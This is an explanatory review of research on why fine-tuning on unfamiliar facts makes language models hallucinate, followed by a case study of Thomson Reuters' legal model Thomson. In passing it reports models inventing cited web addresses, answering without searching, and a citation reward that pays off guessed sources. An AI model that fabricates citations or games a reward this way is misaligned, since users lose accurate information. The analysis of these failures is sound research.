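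A model should also become less confident when important information is missing. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 artificial cases and varied the strength of the evidence, sometimes adding conflicting findings or leaving information out. Confidence fell when information was missing and was higher for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones, even after adjusting for the strength of the evidence. This partly addresses the concern raised by Griot and colleagues. But Nazzal also found that confidence was not reliable in every condition, and that newer or stronger models were not necessarily better at separating right answers from wrong ones. That comparison covered models from OpenAI's GPT family, so it doesn't show whether medical training would make a model's confidence more sensitive to missing evidence.

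Some ordinary exam questions also lack information, though by accident. Ren and colleagues found MedQA questions that refer to a picture the dataset doesn't include. A careful doctor would ask to see the picture, but MedQA gives no marks for that reply and full marks for a lucky guess. Developers who train models to score well on such questions may therefore be teaching them to answer without the evidence they need.

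## Teaching a model new facts by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on correct answers can also teach a model to answer without evidence if those answers contain facts it doesn't already know. In several experiments since 2024, learning such facts made models give wrong answers to other questions, including some they used to get right. A developer can therefore check every line of a training set against an expert source and still end up with a less truthful model.

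### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested a suspicion several researchers had already voiced. Suppose a training example asks where Benedict is and gives the answer as Hubbard County. A model that learned nothing about Benedict in pretraining can't produce that answer from what it knows. Training on the example may teach it the answer, but may also teach it to respond to questions when it lacks the knowledge to answer them.

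To test this, the researchers had to find out which facts were new to the model. They took questions about people, places and works from a collection based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked Google's PaLM 2-S each one 170 times. Each prompt included one of ten sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and sampled 16 more with some randomness.

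| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | always right | – | 24% |
| Maybe known | sometimes right | – | 23% |
| Weakly known | never right | sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned before fine-tuning. It had no option to decline, and they measured hallucination by its accuracy.

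The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. By 50 passes the model had learned everything, and its test accuracy had fallen, most of all in the versions with many unknown facts. A simple formula fits the results well:

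test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the examples are unknown, learning them all lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. When every training fact was unknown, the model's accuracy on the highly known test questions fell from a peak of 96% to 56% after 50 passes through the training set.

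Learning where unfamiliar places are located also made the model worse at other kinds of question, such as who founded a company, although this effect was less than half as large.

Gekhman and colleagues found that developers can avoid most of the harm by stopping training early or removing the unknown facts. They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", an idea that phi-4's developers later used in a more elaborate form. At its best point in training, the ordinary version got 43 of every 100 test questions right and 57 wrong. The version with "I don't know" got 36 right and 22 wrong and declined the rest, which is 7 fewer right answers and 35 fewer wrong ones. Further training did not make the answers it gave less accurate.

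Training on "maybe known" facts produced 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for training only on the facts the model knew best. The "maybe known" facts apparently gave the model practice in recalling things it had only partly learned. The study covered one model and very short answers, but its advice spread quickly, and Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining.

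### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Filtering out unknown facts doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn them. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination after fine-tuning as a kind of forgetting, which researchers have long studied in neural networks that learn one task after another. The paper counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

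Their main experiments used Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 facts that it could already recall reliably and 8,000 that it couldn't recall, such as the country a place is in or the language of a book. They then tested it on other facts that it could already recall reliably but that were not in the training set. Accuracy on these rose to 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop.

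Facts that the model had known only partly suffered more. Accuracy on the "maybe known" category fell from about 64% to 43%.

The remedy that Kaplan and colleagues propose is self-distillation, in which a model learns new material while a penalty keeps its predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. They first train the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format, and save a frozen copy. Then they train it on all 16,000 facts, minimising

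L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_task is the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. L_distill measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the frozen copy's. At each position in the text it equals

τ² × Σ p(w) log( p(w) / q(w) )

where p(w) is the probability that the frozen copy gives to word w, q(w) is the probability that the model in training gives to it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The training averages this over all positions. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty and was 1 in the main experiments. The temperature τ was 0.5, which makes the likeliest words count for more in the comparison.

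Temperature aside, if the copy gives two possible answers 80% and 20% and the model does the same, the penalty is zero. If the model has moved to 50% each, the penalty is about 0.19. The model can still learn that a new answer is right, but it is penalized for every change it makes to its other predictions.

With this penalty, accuracy on the untouched facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned almost all the new facts. The table compares the penalty with other ways of limiting what training changes.

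| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on untouched known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

LoRA, a popular method that saves computing power by training a small set of added parameters, reduced the forgetting by only about a third. Other methods that limited how far the parameters could move did no better.

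The attention and feed-forward rows refer to the two main parts of each layer in a language model. Attention carries information from one word to another, while the feed-forward part processes each word separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it forgot almost nothing it already knew. Training only attention therefore suits a developer who wants to change how a model answers without changing what it knows, but not one who wants to teach it medicine or law.

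Self-distillation also worked on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The attention-only result is less certain for these models. According to an appendix, training all the attention parameters was not enough to prevent forgetting, but the appendix cites results in which this works well.

The 15-point loss came from a training set in which half the examples were unknown facts, and few real training sets would have that many. Kaplan and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9% over three passes, then fell to 79.5% by the fifth. It ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training.

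The score fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below where it started, a difference of about six questions out of 229. After three passes, ordinary fine-tuning had the highest score of any result, which supports the earlier advice to stop in time. But a developer may need the later passes for other reasons. The grader liked ordinary fine-tuning's answers best after the fourth pass, when accuracy on known facts had already dropped to 80.3%.

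### Three explanations for the forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for why learning about one town can make a model forget another. The first is a learned habit of answering without support, which forms because fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, whether or not it knows the answer. In that case, any unfamiliar fact should do similar damage. The second is limited capacity, where the model has room for only so many facts and new ones push out old ones. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. The third is interference. If a model represents similar things in overlapping ways, changing what it has learned about one also changes what it recalls about the others, while unrelated facts should be unaffected.

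To separate these, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They always asked which country a place was in, and the number of places ranged from a thousand to a million.

The model learned all the new facts in every version. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million name-like places, but by no more than 4 points after training on a million random identifiers. The model evidently had room for a million more facts, so limited capacity can't explain the forgetting.

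In another test with 10,000 places, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
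|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The model forgot more the closer the new names were to real ones. The answers made little difference, since replacing the real countries with invented ones or random labels changed the losses by at most 3 points.

A simple model of memory shows why similarity could matter. Suppose the network represents each place as a list of numbers, k, and each country as another list, u. To answer a question, it combines the place's list with its stored associations and picks the country with the highest score. When it learns that new place j belongs to country a, the score of country y for old place h changes by approximately

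η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

The angle brackets denote a measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction, η is the size of the training step, and ū is the average of the country lists, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the representations of the two places. Bergadena and Milan have similar representations, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises Greece's score for Milan. Once that score exceeds Italy's, the model wrongly places Milan in Greece. If a random identifier replaces the name Bergadena, the last factor is small and the scores for Milan barely change.

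The theory explains the ordering in the table but can't predict how much a model will forget. In its full version, forgetting depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with old ones. Using the table's similarities as the overlap, this product is about 200,000 for a million identifiers (0.45² × 1,000,000) and about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places (0.71² × 10,000). The identifiers should therefore cause far more forgetting, but in the experiment they caused less than the places did. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and say it predicts only orderings.

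The experiment is strong evidence for interference, but it does not rule out a learned habit of guessing. A model could learn to guess when it sees something like a town name but not when it sees random characters. Gekhman and colleagues also found that learning the locations of places harmed answers about who founded a company, which interference between similar names doesn't easily explain. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without support. The two causes may well operate together.

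### Which new facts do the most harm

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people so that they could control what a model knew. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on short biographies of 2,000 of them and kept the other 1,000 unknown to it. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four kinds of fact, using unknown people for one kind and known people for the other three.

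When the unknown facts were birth years, accuracy on the birth years of people the model had already learned about was 25%, compared with 55% when all the training facts were known. Accuracy fell similarly in each of the other categories when the unknown facts came from that category. Accuracy on real-world questions also fell, from 20% to between 14% and 18%.

How the unknown facts were mixed with known ones mattered more than their number. A fair number of unfamiliar birth years did little harm when the training set also included familiar ones, but even a few did severe damage when all the birth years were unfamiliar. A developer who adds a small amount of an entirely new kind of information, assuming this is safe, may therefore be taking a greater risk than one who adds more unknown facts alongside known facts of the same kind.

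Dang and colleagues also found that after learning unknown facts, the model paid less attention to the person's name in a question and more to the surrounding words. This may explain why the damage spreads between questions with similar wording. Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy by 16.6% on questions that kept most of their original words but changed in meaning, for example by asking whether a birth year was even instead of odd. It lowered accuracy by only 6.7% on questions that were reworded but kept their meaning. Kaplan and colleagues describe the overlap in their experiment as semantic, but the name Bergadena has no meaning and only looks like the names of real cities.

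A simple remedy is to end the training with known facts. Dang and colleagues trained the model on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the total. The model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and more accurate than one trained on the same examples shuffled together. Ending with known facts helped even when they were of a different kind from the unknown ones, so the benefit does not come only from reviewing the same type of material.

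### Removing or flagging unfamiliar claims

A long expert answer usually contains some claims that are new to the model and some that aren't, so a developer can't just keep or discard the whole answer. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LIMA, a small collection of carefully written answers. One answer cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for a statement about brain cells. The reference may be correct, but if it wasn't in the model's earlier training data, the model can learn from it only that answers about biology should contain a name and a year. It may then invent references, a fault for which Galactica became notorious.

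Wu and colleagues divided human-written answers into single claims and measured how familiar each was to the model. At every word, they compared the probability of alternatives that keep the claim's meaning with the probability of alternatives that contradict it. If the meaning-preserving alternatives have 90% of their combined probability at one word and 50% at another, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. They removed the most uncertain quarter of claims as unfamiliar and had a language model rewrite the rest into fluent answers.

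Most of the training text came from LFRQA, a collection of long answers in seven fields, including biomedicine and finance. The fine-tuned models then wrote biographies and descriptions of less famous subjects, and a fact-checking system measured what share of their claims was true. Removing unfamiliar claims from the training text raised this share in all 32 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B, trained on all seven fields, it rose from 50% to 71% on biographies. The larger Qwen 2.5 14B gained less, from 50% to 54%, probably because less of the text was unfamiliar to it. These models made only three passes through the training text, so stopping early does not always prevent the harm from unfamiliar claims.

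The answers also became less informative after the removal. A judge model, told to ignore whether the claims were true, rated the Llama model's answers worse in every comparison, while the results for Qwen were mixed. Some of the gain in truthfulness may come from saying less, since a model that leaves out obscure details has fewer chances to be wrong.

In a second method, the researchers kept the original answers and added a list of the claims that the model was unsure about. The fine-tuned models learned to write such lists, and their answers were about as informative and truthful as before. But the lists were poor at catching errors. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims not flagged, was between 50% and 55%, where 50% is chance. The lists matched the models' measured uncertainty better, at 57% to 72%. The method made the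 models more honest in that they reported some of their own doubts, but a reader who checked only the flagged claims would miss many of the errors.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several such methods and treats them all as approximations of fine-tuning a model only on what it already knows. It also describes the opposite approach, used by Liu and colleagues (2025), who first add the relevant facts through continued pretraining so that the facts are no longer new to the model when fine-tuning begins.

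### Training a model on its own knowledge

If familiarity matters so much, a model's own writing might make better training text than an encyclopedia. Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, using three models on biographies, plot summaries and medical terms. They fine-tuned each model either on Wikipedia text or on filtered text that the model had written itself. An external filter kept only claims that the relevant Wikipedia article supported. An internal filter kept claims that a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity while it processes a claim, classified as likely true.

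Because shorter answers tend to contain fewer errors, the researchers gave all versions the same number of claims per training example. They also included a version that kept claims at random. When no claims were left, they replaced the answer with a refusal. These are the results for Mistral 7B. "Supported" is the share of claims in its answers that Wikipedia backs up.

| Training text | Biographies: supported | Claims per answer | Declined | Medical terms: supported | Claims per answer | Declined |
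|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% | 34.6% | 66.4 | 0.0% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% | 56.8% | 9.0 | 10.5% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% | 64.1% | 9.9 | 15.7% |
| Own text, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% | 41.1% | 12.7 | 5.5% |
| Own text, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% | 60.9% | 9.9 | 3.3% |
| Own text, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% | 68.8% | 9.3 | 18.3% |

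Training each model on its own text, filtered by its own internal signals, gave the best results for all three models and all three subjects. That text was less accurate than both the externally filtered version and Wikipedia, yet training on it led to fewer false claims. Newman and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar truths in the training text did more harm than familiar errors. The internal filter's advantage over the external one was generally largest for people and topics that rarely appear on the web, which is consistent with this conclusion.

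Much of the improvement in biographies came from making fewer claims. Training on a random selection of the model's own claims, most of which were probably false, did about as well as training on Wikipedia. The best version of the training reduced the average biography from roughly 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims to about 8 supported and 2.5 unsupported, and the model declined 29% of the requests. That is a good trade-off for many uses, but it removes more than half of the correct information. On medical terms, Wikipedia was clearly better than the random selection, so the accuracy of the training data still mattered there.

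The method also depends on trusted text, because the researchers trained the probe on claims they had checked against Wikipedia. For biographies they needed articles on only 250 people, compared with about 7,200 for training on Wikipedia directly. The method works only where the model already knows something about the subject. Newman and colleagues point out that a model with no knowledge of a field would learn to refuse, and that it might refuse more often for people from groups about whom less has been written.

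### When a model learns from its own mistakes

Training a model on its own unfiltered writing can do harm. Many recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. When reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer, it also reinforces all the reasoning before it, whether or not that reasoning is true.

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied how training reinforces a model's own false statements, using six open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers collected false statements from attempts that had ended in a correct answer and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one of the options. After the training step that rewarded the statement,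 models chose it 4.8 percentage points more often on average. For false statements from questions not used in training, the increase was 0.2 points.

Models are often trained to propose an idea, notice that it is wrong and try another, which is useful in mathematics. In these experiments, though, they memorised false facts about as strongly when they had retracted them as when they had not. The effect was largest on the hardest questions, where correct attempts are rare and training reinforces each one more heavily.

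Models also became less likely to reject the false statements. When "None of the above" was the correct option, they picked it 7.2 points less often after training had rewarded the false statement. This is one of the few direct signs in this research that a model becomes more confident in something false, since most of the other experiments measured only accuracy. The changes are modest, and choosing an option in a test is different from making the claim unprompted. But the probability that models assigned to generating the false statements also rose sharply and stayed high.

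Many newer medical models are trained with reinforcement learning on exam questions. If developers reward only the final answer, this training could reinforce false medical statements in reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Atmakuru and Goyal added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, similar in spirit to self-distillation. It reduced the effect by only half a point, but they gave it a very low weight.

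### From short facts to long documents

Most of the evidence on forgetting comes from questions with answers of a few words, and Gekhman and colleagues warn that their advice needs testing on longer text. Studies of long answers by Wu and colleagues and Newman and colleagues support the general finding that unfamiliar claims make a model less truthful, but the size of the effect is harder to generalize. With Alpaca's ordinary instructions, the small Qwen model finished less than 3 points below its starting score. The medical models from the previous case mostly tied with their starting models on exam questions, which would be unlikely if training on millions of articles routinely caused losses of 15 points.

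Models usually learn from textbooks and journals through continued pretraining instead of question-and-answer examples, but this does not remove the danger. When Dang and colleagues used continued pretraining to teach their model unknown birth years, its accuracy on known ones was 56%, compared with 66% for a model that had seen only known facts. With ten times as much training text, the figures were 13% and 82%. They concluded that the harm grows with the number of times training updates the model, which would make large corpora riskier. However, their training text was a string of short questions and answers, without the explanation that surrounds a fact in a textbook.

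Atmakuru and Goyal come closest to how a developer would teach a model from documents. In half of their experiments, they continued pretraining each model on articles and short books, fine-tuned it, and then used reinforcement learning on questions about those texts. The models still made false statements about the documents in 44% to 55% of their reasoning sentences, and they memorised these false statements more strongly than those in the general-knowledge experiments. The researchers did not measure whether learning the documents made the models forget anything else.

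The experiments suggest that textbooks should be safer than collections of court opinions. A textbook surrounds new facts with familiar ones of the same kind, an approach that reduced the harm in the experiment with invented people. Court opinions may introduce categories of detail that the model has never learned, such as docket numbers, and their case names combine surnames that already appear in thousands of other cases. New drugs often have names similar to those of older drugs. If interference works in long documents as it does with invented towns, a model that learns about a new drug could make mistakes about the older ones.

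## Thomson, a legal publisher's model trained for professional work

Thomson Reuters publishes Westlaw, a database of court opinions and legal commentary, and owns the Reuters news agency. In August 2026 it introduced Thomson, a model for law, tax and journalism trained partly on this material. Like most of the medical models, Thomson began as an open model, so its scores can be compared with those of the original.

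Chen, Parker and colleagues describe two versions of the model in *Thomson*. The large one has 397 billion parameters and started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, and the small one has 35 billion and started from Qwen3.6-35B. A team of at most three dozen engineers and scientists developed them in about three months. The final training run for the large model cost less than $450,000, though the whole programme cost about $40 million.

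### Changing the values first

The company first set out to change how Qwen handled political, historical and social questions where credible accounts differ or governments hold official positions. It wanted the model to follow the Public AI Constitution, which Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* describes as an open document by experts from several countries, designed to reflect universal values such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

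Researchers from the company and Imperial wrote prompts that provoked the unwanted behaviour and neutral prompts on the same range of topics. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it began each answer, then subtracted the neutral average from the other average. The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal space that goes with the unwanted behaviour. To weaken it, they changed the model's weights, W, by an amount ΔW such that

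vᵀ(W + ΔW) = (1 − λ) vᵀW

where λ is the fraction of the pattern to remove. Many different changes satisfy this equation. The researchers chose one that puts most of the change where it should disturb the model's other predictions least.

Preference training then reinforced the new behaviour. Experts corrected some of the model's answers to follow the constitution, other models rewrote more of them, and the model learned to prefer the new versions to its own. For the large model, the whole step took about 210 GPU-hours, compared with nearly 88,000 for the training that followed. The company had not yet trained the resulting models, which it calls Snowdon, on its archive.

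### Adding the publisher's text

Thomson Reuters then continued pretraining the model on 200 billion tokens, about 1% of a pool that included public text and its own. Roughly a third of the mix was the publisher's documents, and another third was synthetic text based on them. The rest was general material such as web pages, mathematics and code, which helps preserve what a model learned in earlier training. Thomson Reuters says it has used less than 10% of its proprietary content so far.

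One published example of the synthetic text is based on a court opinion about prisoners Wisconsin was transferring to other prisons. It rewrites the opinion as a short lesson with headings, an analysis and practice questions, keeping the names of the key cases but dropping most of the citation details. Phi-4's developers found that a model trained on web pages rewritten this way recalled fewer facts, though Thomson was also trained on original documents. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic text can contain hallucinations and plan to address this in their next round of data curation.

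Continued pretraining damaged skills that Qwen had gained from instruction tuning. The company tried gentler methods, including lower learning rates, shorter runs and LoRA, but they reduced what the model learned about as much as what it forgot. After later training, none of these models beat one that had skipped continued pretraining altogether. It worked better to train hard and then average the result with the earlier model, weight by weight:

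θ = α × θ_after + (1 − α) × θ_before

Model merging reverses part of the new training after it ends, and a smaller α keeps less of that training. Self-distillation instead penalises changes while the model is learning.

With strong training and a small α, the merged model did better on both professional and general tests than a model that had the same amount of later training but no continued pretraining. This is the best evidence that the added text helped. But a third of that text was general, and Chen and colleagues did not try the same amount of training on general text alone. They also combined many scores into standardised averages, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model made fewer false statements.

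### Teaching the model to search and cite

The company then gave the model more preference training, again using pairs of answers. It skipped the usual stage of fine-tuning on example answers because it had found that such fine-tuning causes rapid forgetting. For many of the pairs, a model wrote a question that one of the publisher's documents could answer. A judge model that could see the document then chose the best of several candidate answers.

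Other pairs taught the model to summarise accurately. In one, the source is an English court document about lay helpers, which says judges may let a helper speak for a litigant in certain circumstances. The rejected summary says "exceptional circumstances", a stricter test that the document doesn't contain. It also says the document refers to a case that it never mentions, and gets the case's reference wrong.

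Qwen also often answered research questions without searching. Given search tools and questions about the news, the large model did this in 81% of first turns. A typical answer of this kind cited seven invented web addresses. After the first round of preference training, the share fell to 14%. Only the large model received a second round, which included pairs that favoured searching over answering from memory.

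In the last stage, reinforcement learning, part of the reward depended on citations. The scoring checked that each cited authority exists, that the written reference and the link lead to the same document, and that the format is right. It also rewarded variety:

D = (number of different sources) / Σ √nᵢ

where nᵢ is how often the answer cites source i. An answer that cites one source once and another twice scores 2 / (1 + √2), or 0.83. The square root means that the penalty for citing a source again is mild.

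The most important part checks whether the sources support the answer. A judge model divides the answer into individual claims and compares each with the sources cited in the same paragraph. A claim earns 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support, 0.1 if it has no citation, 0.05 if the source is irrelevant and 0 if the source contradicts it. The score is the average across all claims.

These values encourage the model to guess at citations. An uncited claim is worth 0.1, a claim with a supportive source 1, and a claim with an irrelevant source 0.05. If a source must be either supportive or irrelevant, adding it raises the expected value whenever the chance of support is above about 5% (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.1). Kalai and colleagues criticised ordinary benchmarks for a similar incentive. The check that sources exist at least discourages the model from inventing them.

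During the first stage of reinforcement learning, the share of the small model's claims with full support rose from 47% to 65%, and the share without a citation fell from 13% to 1%. Irrelevant citations also fell from about 19% to 14%, so the model had learned to do more than add citations everywhere. The share of claims contradicted by their sources hardly changed.

### The trained models and their starting models

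The table shows scores for each starting model, for Snowdon, and for the finished Thomson. All are percentages, or scores out of 100.

| | Large: Qwen | Large: Snowdon | Large: Thomson | Small: Qwen | Small: Snowdon | Small: Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 54.1 | 49.9 | 54.4 | 21.2 | 22.1 | 22.5 |
| Legal reports: claims supported by citations | 85 | 71 | 83 | 84 | 79 | 87 |
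| Legal reports: completeness | 82 | 71 | 87 | 71 | 69 | 81 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 56.3 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | 78.5 | 91.5 | 98.5 |
| Resisting misleading or harmful prompts | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 | 89.2 | 87.7 | 89.1 |

The large model's factual recall did not change meaningfully. With 1,000 questions, even the small model's gain of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance. SimpleQA Verified covers subjects such as sport, art and geography, about which court opinions contain little, so the result mainly shows that the new training did not erase old facts. Like phi-4's score, this is an F1 score, and Chen and colleagues do not report how often each model declined to answer, so it could hide a change in honesty.

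The legal reports answer 53 research questions, mostly written by lawyers with more than ten years' experience. A judge model again checks claims against their cited sources, and completeness measures how many points on an expert's checklist a report covers. After training on professional text, the large model's reports were more complete, but slightly fewer of their claims were supported. In tax, completeness rose by 12 points and support fell by 3; in journalism, completeness rose by 8 and support fell by 1. The drops in support are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the training made the large model's claims better supported.

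The small model's support scores rose in all three fields, by 3 points in law, 21 in tax and 7 in journalism, possibly because it received the citation rewards in both stages of reinforcement learning. The large model received them only in the first stage, when it practised writing reports. The large model's second stage rewarded covering an expert's checklist, which fits its gain in completeness. The relevance of the small model's legal reports, however, fell from 99 to 86.

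Both models improved at legal tasks. The large model's score rose from 70.6 to 85.7 on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of longer legal assignments. It also rose from 40.9 to 56.3 on a test of finding drafting errors in contracts and from 86.8 to 90.8 on bar exam questions, but hardly changed on law school exams.

Some of this gain is possible without training. When the company had the large Qwen model write three answers and combine them into one, the model's average on four groups of tests rose from 65.1 to 71.2. Thomson scored 71.9 with a single answer. Much of the training's benefit may therefore have come from making the model more reliable at using knowledge it already had. However, Thomson kept a clear lead on contract errors, and combining several answers raised its own score by another 2 points.

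The measures to prevent forgetting mostly worked. The main loss was in coding, where the score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The large model's average across nine general categories rose from 73.5 to 76.7, but it rose by less than a point without the long-document category, where the score jumped from 53.0 to 75.3. Snowdon had already scored 74.6 in that category. A light edit of a model's values is unlikely to teach it to read long documents, so Qwen's low score may reflect a problem with the test run.

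The general factuality score is harder to interpret. In the main results table, the large model's score falls from 76.2 to 73.7, but a later chart implies that Qwen started at 71.6, which would make the change a gain. Besides SimpleQA Verified, the score covers questions about documents that contradict each other, where the model scored 99.3 before and 99.1 after, and questions about documents that lack the answer, where the right response is "unknown". If the score did fall and includes no other tests, the large model must have become worse at answering "unknown" when a document lacks the answer.

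### Arguments built on overruled cases

If a report accurately describes a ruling that a later court has overturned, the judge model can still count the claim as supported by its citation. The robustness score includes 401 scenarios that test more directly whether a model will rely on overturned law. In each, a user asks for a passage of legal argument that relies on an overruled case, and the model should refuse or explain why the case is unusable.

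The other half of the robustness score is Query Sufficiency, a test of 144 legal questions with important facts missing. One concerns a goat that injured two farmhands, but doesn't give the state or the goat's owner. The large model improved from 52.7 to 57.9, and the small one from 55.7 to 59.4. This is modest evidence of greater honesty, because a model that notices missing facts is less likely to answer confidently without them. However, because every question has something missing and the scoring penalises missed gaps more than false alarms, the test can't show whether the model also asks for facts it doesn't need.

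Since the large model got better at detecting missing facts, its lower robustness score must come from the overruled cases. If the score is a simple average of the two tests, the model's correct responses on overruled cases fell from about 81% to 63%. At that rate, a lawyer who asked it to argue from an overruled case would get the improper argument, or another wrong response, more than a third of the time. By the same calculation, the small model improved from 42% to 53%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 99%.

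The professional text probably did not cause the drop. Snowdon scored only about 33% on the overruled cases before it had trained on the publisher's documents, and later training reversed more than half of the drop. The edit to the model's values may have weakened its general tendency to resist a user's instructions along with its evasiveness about politics. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

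### Political neutrality and what it cost

The large model's political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 97.3, the largest change in the table. It had already reached 85.3 as Snowdon, so about three quarters of the gain came from the constitution, before any training on the publisher's archive.

The rest came during stages that mixed professional text with further training on the constitution. Experts listed contested issues in more than 100 countries, such as Turkey's withdrawal from a treaty on violence against women. Software then generated provocative questions about them, including one from a user who wants help arguing that Turkey is "a barbaric country that hates women". The reward penalised both partisan answers and refusals to discuss the subject. Professional text may have contributed to the last 12 points, but this training is a more likely cause because it targeted the behaviour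 directly.

The change in values temporarily made the large model less reliable. Between Qwen and Snowdon, its score on short factual questions fell by 4.2 points, and the share of supported claims in legal reports fell by 14 points. On 2,700 prompts designed to provoke hallucinations, unverifiable claims or overreliance on the model, the share of acceptable responses fell from 94.7% to 65.2%. Later training raised it to 89.8%.

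The team's first checks had missed most of this. In those checks, general ability stayed within a point of its starting value and refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 points. But the team ran them with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off and did not test long research reports. The evidence from the prompts that revealed the problem is also limited, because a language model graded the responses and nobody compared its grades with human judgements.

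The small model lost much less during the same step, and its factual recall rose slightly. The loss from changing a model's values may therefore depend on the model or the particular edit. Either way, a high neutrality score is not evidence that a model's other statements are reliable.

### What legal experts preferred

For a blind comparison with rival systems, the company recruited 35 attorney editors, who ranged from recent graduates to senior staff. They wrote 3,035 tasks, 2,009 of them legal, based on how they would use a language model at work. For each task they saw two anonymous answers in random order, one from the large Thomson and one from a randomly chosen rival. Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while the rivals, three versions of OpenAI's GPT and two of Anthropic's Claude, could search the web.

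On legal tasks, the editors preferred Thomson in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the rival, and preferred the rival in 26% to 33%. They also rated each answer separately, with 100 points for "yes", 50 for "somewhat" and 0 for "no". The table shows how far Thomson's average on legal tasks was above or below each rival's.

| Rival | Legal soundness | Completeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
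| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | +7.9 | +7.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.2 | +6.5 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +1.6 | +9.5 | +9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.4 | +7.5 | +8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.8 | +5.1 | +7.2 |

The editors found Thomson's answers more complete and useful, but about as legally sound as the others. This matches the automatic tests, in which the large model's reports became more complete without becoming better supported. A more complete answer contains more statements for a lawyer to check. The blinding may have been imperfect, because an experienced legal editor could recognise an answer full of Westlaw links.

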